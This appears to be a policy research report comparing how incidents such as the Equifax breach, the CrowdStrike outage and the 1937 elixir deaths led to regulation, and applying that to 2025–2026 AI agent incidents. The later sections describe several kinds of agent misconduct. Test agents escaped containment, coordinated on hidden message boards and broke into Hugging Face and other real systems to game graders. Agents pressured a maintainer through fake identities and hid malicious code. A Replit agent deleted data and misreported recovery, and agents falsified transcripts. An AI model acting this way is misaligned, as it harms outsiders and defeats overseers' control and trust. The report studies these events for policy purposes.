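In 2017, hackers stole personal data on nearly half of all Americans from Equifax, a company that keeps credit records. Congress held hearings and passed a law making credit freezes free. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security software company, crashed millions of computers and grounded thousands of flights. Congress held a hearing in response.

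### The selection problem

People who study how incidents change rules usually start from a rule and look for the incident behind it. If only ten of 100 serious incidents lead to new rules, someone who examines just those ten will still find an incident before every rule, and may conclude that incidents usually lead to rules. Social scientists call this error selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one is trying to explain.

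Historians can easily compile long lists of rules that followed disasters. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) goes back to the mining and railway accidents of the nineteenth century, which led to workplace safety laws and compulsory safety equipment. Such lists don't show what share of incidents were followed by new rules, which is the figure needed for a forecast.

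When incidents are common, a rule's timing is also weak evidence that an incident caused it. Drones crash so often that almost any drone rule will come soon after a crash. An incident therefore counts as a trigger only if the rule-makers cited it.

The Equifax and CrowdStrike incidents were both enormous, but neither changed the rules much. Including them partly offsets the focus on the six cases in which rules did tighten. All eight cases were hand-picked, so they cannot show how often incidents change rules. These two cases can show what a new rule requires besides a large incident. They are also a reason to include incidents that drew no penalty in any history of AI agents.

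### Equifax, 2017

Equifax collects people's borrowing histories and sells them to lenders. In March 2017 it received a warning about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a common tool for building websites. A fix was available, but Equifax failed to install it on the site where people disputed errors in their credit files. Hackers got in through that site in May and copied data for about eleven weeks. They took names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, which Americans use to prove who they are and can rarely change. Equifax noticed the breach at the end of July, told the public on 7 September, and eventually estimated that it had affected about 147 million people.

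The news was sudden and public enough to count as a potential focusing event. The chief executive, Richard Smith, left within three weeks and then appeared at four congressional hearings in three days.

Congress's next important vote on the subject made companies like Equifax harder to sue. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, had just issued a rule that would have stopped many financial companies from using their contracts to block class actions. Supporters cited Equifax as a reason to keep the rule, but on 24 October, less than three weeks after the last hearing, the Senate voted 51 to 50 to repeal it.

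In May 2018 Congress did pass one measure for people whose data had been stolen, which made credit freezes free. Credit bureaus had often charged up to $10 for one. A freeze stops new lenders from seeing a person's credit file, which makes it harder for a thief to borrow in that person's name. The measure does not require anyone to prevent breaches, and it was a small part of a law that mainly loosened the rules for banks.

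Congress has never passed a general law on how companies must secure personal data. Versions of one bill had circulated for years, and in January 2018 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner proposed automatic penalties for credit bureaus that would have cost Equifax at least $1.5 billion. But supporters of a federal law disagreed about its purpose. Many businesses wanted one national standard to replace the differing state laws, while more than 30 state attorneys general objected that such a bill would weaken the protection their residents already had. In Kingdon's account, change requires a ready proposal, and in this case several rival proposals blocked each other.

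Equifax's main penalty was a July 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the CFPB and most of the states. It agreed to pay at least $575 million and up to $700 million, or less than $5 for each person affected. People who already had credit monitoring could ask for $125 in cash instead of free monitoring, but the settlement set aside only $31 million for this, enough for 248,000 full payments. Millions applied, so most got far less than $125.

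The FTC could not fine a company for a first violation of its data security rules, and the Equifax settlement's $100 million federal penalty went to the CFPB. Courts convicted two Equifax employees, but for trading on news of the breach before it was public.

It was also hard to identify anyone the breach had clearly hurt. In 2020 the Justice Department charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft, which suggests the thieves wanted the data for espionage rather than fraud. A small added risk for 147 million people is a serious harm in total, but campaigners had no identifiable victim like Jesse Gelsinger to point to. People couldn't punish Equifax by leaving either, because its main customers are lenders.

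Some rules did tighten. New York made credit bureaus register and follow its cybersecurity rules in 2018, and in 2021 the FTC added detailed requirements, such as encryption, to an existing security rule that covers credit bureaus. New York and the FTC both used powers they already had, as NHTSA did when it ordered companies to report driverless car crashes.

### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks, so a fault in it can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a configuration file that used 21 inputs when the software supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing input made the software access memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not start up properly to receive a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

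Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. They were concentrated in large organisations, and the outage also hit banks and hospitals, according to ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*. Parametrix, an insurance company, used a model to estimate that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and claims it lost $550 million, although Gizmodo noted that it saved $50 million on fuel.

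A CrowdStrike executive apologised to a House subcommittee that September. The company began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over them. Microsoft started work on letting security software run outside the core of Windows. An apology and changes made by the companies themselves are the two mildest steps on the scale from apology to personal criminal liability.

The courts have mostly sided with CrowdStrike. The table shows where the cases stood in mid-2026, based mainly on the *Commitments and Contingencies* note in CrowdStrike's annual report and on its next quarterly report (CrowdStrike (2026)).

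| Who sued | Main claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | The company had made misleading statements | A court dismissed the case in January 2026, and nobody appealed |
| Shareholders suing on the company's behalf | Its directors and officers had failed in their duties | Courts dismissed the remaining cases in March and April 2026 |
| Airline passengers | Negligence and public nuisance | A court dismissed the case in June 2025, and an appeals court agreed in May 2026 |
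| Delta | Gross negligence, computer trespass and other claims | A judge let much of the case proceed in May 2025, and the two sides are gathering evidence |

The airline passengers who sued CrowdStrike over its mass outage had paid for hotels and new flights or missed work. They lost because a 1978 airline deregulation law overrides state-law claims of this kind (Bloomberg Tax, *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*, 2025). The Fifth Circuit (2026), the appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the dismissal in a one-word decision. The passengers then asked all of the court's judges to rehear the case (Chiem, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*, 2026).

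Delta has a better chance. It alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer, and the judge ruled that Delta can try to prove gross negligence, as Stempel reported for Reuters. But contracts for security software usually exclude or cap damages, a lawyer told Security Management, so even a win might bring little money. CrowdStrike also blames Delta's old computer systems for its slow recovery, and has sued Delta in return.

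By the end of April 2026, the incident had cost CrowdStrike about $196 million in legal and other expenses, after insurance and not counting concessions to customers. That is less than 4% of Parametrix's estimate of the losses. The company still had $8.8 billion of contracted work to deliver, so most customers seem to have stayed.

The United States has no new software liability law. The Biden administration had called for one in March 2023, but its proposal was an outline that did not specify how careful a software company would have to be. It also mainly addressed flaws that let hackers in, whereas CrowdStrike's product failed without an attack. The proposal was therefore much less ready than the market access rule, which the SEC had already drafted when the flash crash happened.

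No federal agency supervises the quality of ordinary business software. The Transportation Department regulates airlines, so it investigated how Delta treated stranded passengers, but it closed the case without any effect on CrowdStrike (iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*). The companies that lost most also have lawyers, insurance and some bargaining power, so they may prefer a private deal to a campaign for a new law. United Airlines' insurer, for example, refuses to pay the claim, arguing that third parties have already compensated United in full (Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*).

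Four months before the outage, the European Parliament approved a law that will make software companies strictly liable for some harm from defective products sold from 9 December 2026. The law covers harm to individuals, such as injury or damaged property, but not a company's lost revenue.

### The elixir deaths of 1937

A much smaller disaster changed American drug law within nine months. In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug against infections. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and had checked the mixture only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. The FDA puts the number of deaths at 107, many of them children. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives 105.

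Selling an untested drug was legal. The FDA could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", a term for a solution containing alcohol, but it contained no alcohol.

Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. Its passage has become a standard example of what Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), call the "tragedy narrative". In this account, public anger over a dramatic event pushes politicians to regulate. Carpenter and Sin trace the idea back decades and note that it competes with the theory that industries capture their regulators.

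David Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the original bill, published *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* soon after the Act passed. He wrote that the bill had been before Congress since June 1933 and that there was seldom any doubt that some law would pass. He also thought the public had hardly noticed the bill. Newspapers, which depended on advertisements for medicines, gave it little space. Five months after it became law, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it.

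Cavers admitted he was a biased judge, but his account fits the FDA's own history. Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that by 1937 the two sides had settled most of their arguments but Congress had stalled, and that the deaths hastened the final vote.

Cavers held the deaths "directly responsible" for the bill's most important drug provision, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The drafters of 1933 had kept the existing system, in which the FDA acted after a violation, and Cavers thought anything like licensing would have been politically impossible then. He believed that even the original bill might not have prevented the deaths. Senator Royal Copeland introduced a separate bill on new drugs within weeks of the deaths, and Congress added the idea to the main bill. This is a partial exception to Kingdon's rule that the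 winning proposal is older than the incident, because the strictest part of the older bill was added after the deaths.

Supporters of the law had advantages that critics of Equifax and CrowdStrike lacked. The victims could be identified, and one mother wrote to President Roosevelt about her young daughter's death. The FDA already existed and had spent years collecting evidence against the old law, including an exhibition of dangerous products that a journalist nicknamed the "Chamber of Horrors". The drug industry was powerful, but Cavers thought it held back because a public victory over safety rules might scare away its customers. Equifax had less reason to hold back, because most of the people whose data it holds are not its customers.

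### Do bigger disasters bring more change?

Case studies cannot show how often disasters change policy, but a comparison of many countries might. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested whether exposure to floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards was associated with policy change in 85 countries, using a database of 10,976 events from 1970 to 2011.

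Nohrstedt and colleagues measured policy with scores that governments gave themselves under a United Nations agreement on reducing disaster risk. Each government rated its progress on 22 activities, such as early warning, from 1 to 5. The change in policy was a country's average score for 2011–2015 minus its average for 2007–2011. To measure exposure, they divided the country's events, deaths, people affected and economic losses in 2007–2011 by its long-term averages. A result above 1 meant the period was worse than average for that country.

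Nohrstedt and colleagues found a very weak and slightly negative relationship between how bad a country's disasters were in a period and how much its score improved. If disasters drove reform, the relationship should have been positive. The result held when they used different long-term averages and accounted for income, starting scores and hazard type. In Chile, economic losses were 5.5 times the 30-year average, and its score rose by 0.85, the second-largest rise. In Japan, which had the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident, losses were 3.4 times the average and the score did not change.

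The study's main weakness is its self-assigned scores, because officials in different countries may judge progress differently. The scores are also too broad to reflect some important reforms. Japan's score for change was zero, even though it replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012 after Fukushima showed that the old one was too close to the industry. Scores this broad could also miss a new duty to report drone flights or software failures.

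*Policy Shock* (2017) covers disasters that are closer to technological ones. About 20 contributors compared responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. They found that responses ranged from cosmetic measures that hid inaction to stricter standards and reorganised agencies. Wiener (2014), one of the book's editors, wrote that crises "sometimes" spur new rules, and listed surprise, an identified victim and an identified villain among the factors that make new rules more likely. He also suggested that the same event may cause more scandal in a safer society, because people there are less used to such events.

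Comparing countries after the same accident avoids part of the selection problem, because the accident is the same and only the response differs. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its nuclear power stations and France kept most of its own running, so the accident alone cannot explain both decisions. But the crises in the book are among the most famous of their kind, so the book is better evidence of how governments respond than of how often they do.

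The findings on natural hazards apply only partly to technologies. Unlike an earthquake, a faulty drug or program has a maker whom regulators can fine and victims can sue, which should make new rules more likely after an accident. New technologies also start with fewer rules, which leaves more room to tighten them. However, their makers often have lobbyists, which could make new rules less likely.

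The weak link between damage and reform probably carries over to AI agents. One death at the University of Pennsylvania led to inspections across the country, while the theft of 147 million people's data led to free credit freezes. A proper test would need a list of technological incidents that someone compiled before knowing which ones led to new rules.

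## AI agent incidents from 2025 to late 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face. Within two weeks of OpenAI admitting this, Anthropic and a British government institute disclosed that agents in their own tests had also attacked outsiders. The known harm was small, as in earlier accidents where agents deleted business data. But most public information about the incidents comes from the organisations that ran the agents, and some victims had noticed nothing until those organisations told them.

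### Accidents that ended in apology or repair

In an agent incident, an AI agent takes a significant action that its operator did not instruct or authorise. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose users create software by describing it. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission. It deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and wrongly told him the data could not be recovered. Lemkin recovered it himself, so he mainly lost time. Replit's chief executive apologised, offered him a refund and separated customers' test databases from their live ones.

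In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the graph-drawing software Matplotlib, rejected a change that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post attacking his character and motives. The harm fell on Shambaugh, and at first he could not tell who was running the agent, much as aviation regulators often could not tell who had flown a drone. The owner later came forward anonymously and denied telling the agent to write the post.

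That April, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude model deleted the live data of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings. The backups disappeared too. Rental firms that had never chosen to use the agent had to reconstruct their bookings until Railway, the hosting company, restored the data.

No court or regulator is known to have penalised anyone for these three incidents. Leniency is easy to understand in the Replit and PocketOS cases, because the users had chosen the tools and recovered their data. It is harder to justify in Shambaugh's case, because he had not chosen to use the agent.

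### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 incident began during a cyber evaluation, a test of how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. OpenAI was running a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

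Estimates of how many agents OpenAI launched differ. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit METR and the research group Redwood Research, gives "tens of thousands". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told the hearing it was about 10,000. The sources agree on the other figures. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

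OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant those observations were. Their staff rebuilt the affected service, which unintentionally wiped the agents' message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July agents had set up a new message board. Knight Capital's staff had also missed warnings before its trading software failed.

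The difficulty of the tasks helps explain what the agents did. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and some were impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents had obtained the right answers by cheating, but they predicted in their written reasoning that an automatic grader would reject answers found that way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI (2026) had said in its first public account, on 21 July, that they were after the solutions. OpenAI's grader did not check how agents had found their answers, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

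The agents first took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company. They then found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and used them to get into Hugging Face's internal systems. They ran programs on dozens of servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also used four accounts on four other online services. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full control of a group of research computers inside OpenAI.

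The agents sometimes noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. In one transcript OpenAI published, an agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then went back to looking for a solution. Another agent paused over the same issue, and a third posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and information for the group.

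Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to autonomous agents running on an unknown model. The company had reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cited people familiar with the investigation as saying the FBI had been told. The commercial AI models Hugging Face first tried using to investigate refused to analyse records of the attack, because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then used a downloadable model on its own computers.

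OpenAI first said, correctly, that its own security team had discovered the activity. But the timeline it published in August dates the first alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. OpenAI connected the activity to the breach on 20 July and announced its role the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed "there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

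Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

### How far outsiders could check OpenAI's account

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. METR reports that OpenAI gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts and invited them back twice when they asked for more data. OpenAI was much more open with them than gene therapy researchers were with NIH before Jesse Gelsinger died.

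But OpenAI also chose which dates they could study. They could not examine the earlier training runs, the later break-in to OpenAI's own network, or the company's response. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted this.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which they called "often-unreliable". Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. METR admitted that its concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission is to METR's credit, but it also shows how difficult it is to investigate a company that can refuse access.

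### Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cyber evaluations. It found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, dates the earliest to April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

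| Model | What it did | What it did after signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Continued the attack in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, then used a security company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems | Continued, after its reasoning concluded that this was still a simulation |
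| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Anthropic described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what people intend. This reasonably describes much of what happened, because someone who believes a target is fictional has no reason to spare it. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which identified the company as real in its reasoning in all four runs. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest model had stopped, but acknowledged that three incidents are too few to show a trend and that this model had gone further than it should have before stopping.

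On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff had run one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. They had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

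In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

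Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These counts alone don't show that Mythos 5 is much more dangerous, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and usable accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. AISI had also set up some tasks wrongly, so they appeared to have no legitimate solution. This resembles the unsolved tasks in OpenAI's test, although in some runs the agent misbehaved even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

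The misbehaviour began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI had no system monitoring the test itself, though it had had some time since the announcement to add one. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

### The autumn disclosures

On 7 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents had used the site as a message board and that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed more cases of agents getting out of their test environments.

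On 8 October Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. An official said that the department had processed none of them and that its systems were not compromised (Aydogan 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The forms were incomplete, and Cross writes that the agents filed them after practice websites failed to load.

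The next day Anthropic published a report on this and other unintended actions. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. The model was assigned to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms.

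The tip went to spam, and the police never investigated it. They learned of it only after Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". They had reason to complain, because a false tip could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

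Anthropic's summer review covered only cyber evaluations, so it missed the police tip, which the model had sent 12 days before Anthropic published its findings. The 19 visa applications in August came after Anthropic had promised to monitor its tests more closely. In October, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. EconoTimes was still covering the two incidents on 5 December, in *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

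### How serious the incidents were

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks people overreacted. In *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, written just after AISI's disclosure, he pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all been running artificial tests with the normal safety features removed. He called the capabilities dazzling but wrote that "the real world harm is negligible; arguably it is zero". He was more worried about a suspected Iranian attack on American water systems, which had nothing to do with AI and got far less coverage in Britain.

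Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. "These are our warning shots," he told the Senate hearing in September, according to Liu. "Next time, we may not be so lucky." He argued that models are improving faster than the tools for monitoring them. OpenAI also called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and said that many other models, including ones anyone can download, would soon have similar abilities.

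Martin is mostly right about the harm, though "zero" is too low. Nobody was hurt, and no victim has reported losses close to the scale of the CrowdStrike outage. But Hugging Face had to clean up after a serious break-in, and Claude copied credentials from companies that had nothing to do with its tests. The Morris worm was also costly, even though it destroyed no files.

He was less convincing when he said these conditions were unlikely outside tests for now. Replit's and PocketOS's agents caused damage in ordinary use. The false tip came from a model that Anthropic already sold to businesses, though Martin could not have known about that case. These incidents were much milder than the attack on Hugging Face, which needed a very capable model, weakened safeguards and poor monitoring. But anyone who downloads a model can run it without safeguards or monitoring, so the most important protection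 left is that downloadable models are less capable, and that will not last long if OpenAI is right.

Models cheat often, which also lends some support to Hobbhahn's reading. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported METR's finding that at least one in six of frontier models' successes on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. It also cited AISI tests in which every frontier model had cheated or tried to. The Hugging Face break-in grew out of an attempt to cheat, although cheating on a test is very different from attacking a third party.

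Neither man thinks the testing should have continued as it was. Martin called it "indefensible" and wanted owners who fail to set proper limits on their agents to be liable for what the agents do. They differ mainly on how urgent the danger is, which depends on how soon such behaviour will spread beyond tests. Nobody has good data on that, and AISI said it could not yet tell how likely the behaviour was in other conditions, or to what extent its agents had mistaken the real world for a fictional one.

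### What incident counts can show

Even counting one incident is difficult. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has at least three entries in its AI incident monitor on the events at OpenAI and Hugging Face. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) classes the break-in as direct harm to property, but *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), dated eleven days later, states that no direct harm had occurred yet. *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) followed in August. The separate AI Incident Database treats the whole affair as one incident. Counting agents instead would give 700, and counting the actions that Hugging Face recorded would give more than 17,000.

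The larger problem is that companies decide what to look for and what to publish.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | Who noticed it first | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 10 to 13 July | Hugging Face | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Claude and three organisations | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | 30 July |
| AISI's hacking challenge | 25 to 28 July | AISI, on 28 July | 4 August |
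| False police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September | 9 October |
| Visa applications | May and August | Anthropic, by 8 October | 9 October |

Only Hugging Face caught the agents before the organisation running them did. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the break-in. At the September hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents may never become public, and the table supports his concern.

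The cluster of incidents between July and October at least partly reflects increased searching, so it does not show that agents suddenly became more dangerous. Anthropic found its first three because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search. NIH likewise found hundreds of missing reports only after Gelsinger's death led it to ask for them. More capable models may also have contributed, but the disclosure dates are not enough to separate the two explanations. The accidents at Replit, Matplotlib and PocketOS became known because the people affected complained in public. A business that quietly restored its data from a backup would not appear in any count.

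Voluntary disclosure can also make the more open companies look worse. Anthropic has published details of its failures, while a company that has announced none may not have looked for them. Companies can also disclose in stages. OpenAI did not mention the message board in its 21 July account, and first described it in a talk on 5 August, according to Fortune (2026).

The disclosures show that agents from at least two companies have broken into outsiders' systems without anyone telling them to attack those targets, and that agents have deceived real people while trying to complete a task. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Anthropic found break-ins in about one in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed, which covered many kinds of cyber evaluation. AISI found unsanctioned actions in one in 12 runs of a single hard challenge, with the internet deliberately left open. Neither rate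 applies to the far larger number of agents that businesses use every day.

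## How governments, courts and companies responded to the agent incidents

OpenAI admitted on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. State officials wrote to the company within two weeks, and California sued it in November. But by early December, no court or regulator was known to have penalised anyone for an agent incident. Federal officials relied on warnings and voluntary guidance. Laws in California and the European Union already required AI companies to report serious incidents, but lawmakers had designed them for much more serious harm.

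| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI | Formal notice to preserve records |
| September | A Senate subcommittee investigates OpenAI | Request for answers by 1 October |
| 29 September | A nonprofit sues OpenAI | No ruling yet |
| 29 September | The White House announces an executive order and an accord with AI companies | The accord is voluntary |
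| 9 October | A White House task force tells companies to report incidents | No penalty named |
| By mid-October | The EU's AI Office investigates OpenAI's report on the break-in | Uses the EU's AI Act |
| 16 October | Three federal agencies publish practices for handling incidents | Voluntary |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | No ruling yet |

### Letters, a Senate inquiry and stalled bills

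The 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to keep every record of the break-in, including any notes an agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping the company's controls (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). They alleged that the model had operated without adequate safeguards or oversight (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The notice imposed no penalty, but it was useful because nearly all the evidence was on OpenAI's own computers and its staff had already accidentally wiped the agents' first message board.

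In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation through the disaster management subcommittee he chairs. He sent 16 questions to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Solender and Curi's *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not done more once its researchers knew the agents were out of control, and complained that the company had removed important details from its public report. Altman declined to testify at the subcommittee's hearing on 30 September. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only five days earlier.

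Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party, which worried that new rules would help China. Liu reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents operate freely in its economy. His argument is a good answer to the claim that China would ignore the danger, but American rules could still slow American companies more than Chinese ones.

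Members of Congress proposed several bills. Two House members, one from each party, were introducing a bill to create security standards for agents, Sabin reported on 3 September in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). It would also override state AI laws. A similar dispute over state laws had helped to block federal data security legislation after the Equifax breach. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill, as Solender wrote in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Their bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI.

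By 16 September, Congress had essentially lost its chance to pass a law before November's midterm elections, according to Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026). None of these bills is known to have passed since.

### Federal reporting is voluntary

Federal officials have told AI companies to report agent incidents, but the companies have no clear legal duty to obey. On 29 September the White House announced an accord with the industry and an executive order on "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. The companies accepted responsibility for developing their technology safely and agreed to several "layers of controls and audits". President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that nobody can enforce it in court.

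The task force, named the Super Intelligence Force, issued its warning on 9 October, just after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip. Its leaders told companies to report incidents promptly and repair any harm, and said that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

The warning named no penalty, and the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Some journalists still called the warning a mandate, including Aydogan in a report on the visa applications. The government had not yet built a system to receive the reports it was demanding, and it gave that job to Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence. The task force has until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

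A day later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published official guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its first sentence describes all ten of its practices, which include notifying the government, as "voluntary". The federal response has therefore reached only the second step, voluntary restraint, on the scale from apology to personal criminal liability. Companies may comply anyway to avoid harsher measures, as most biotechnology firms did with NIH's rules for recombinant DNA, which did not bind them.

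### What counts as a control incident

The three agencies also wrote the most useful official definition of an agent incident so far. They define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker directed, and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits can be explicit or implicit, but they must exist to define the task or to keep it under human oversight. If a criminal hijacks an agent with hidden instructions on a web page, the agent's resulting actions are therefore not a control incident.

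A near-miss did not become a control incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

A control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a nonprofit's court complaint, which alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May and seized administrator control of an internal tool on 26 June, both before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been required to report such incidents, the duty would first have arisen about six weeks before the attack, when somebody could still have prevented it.

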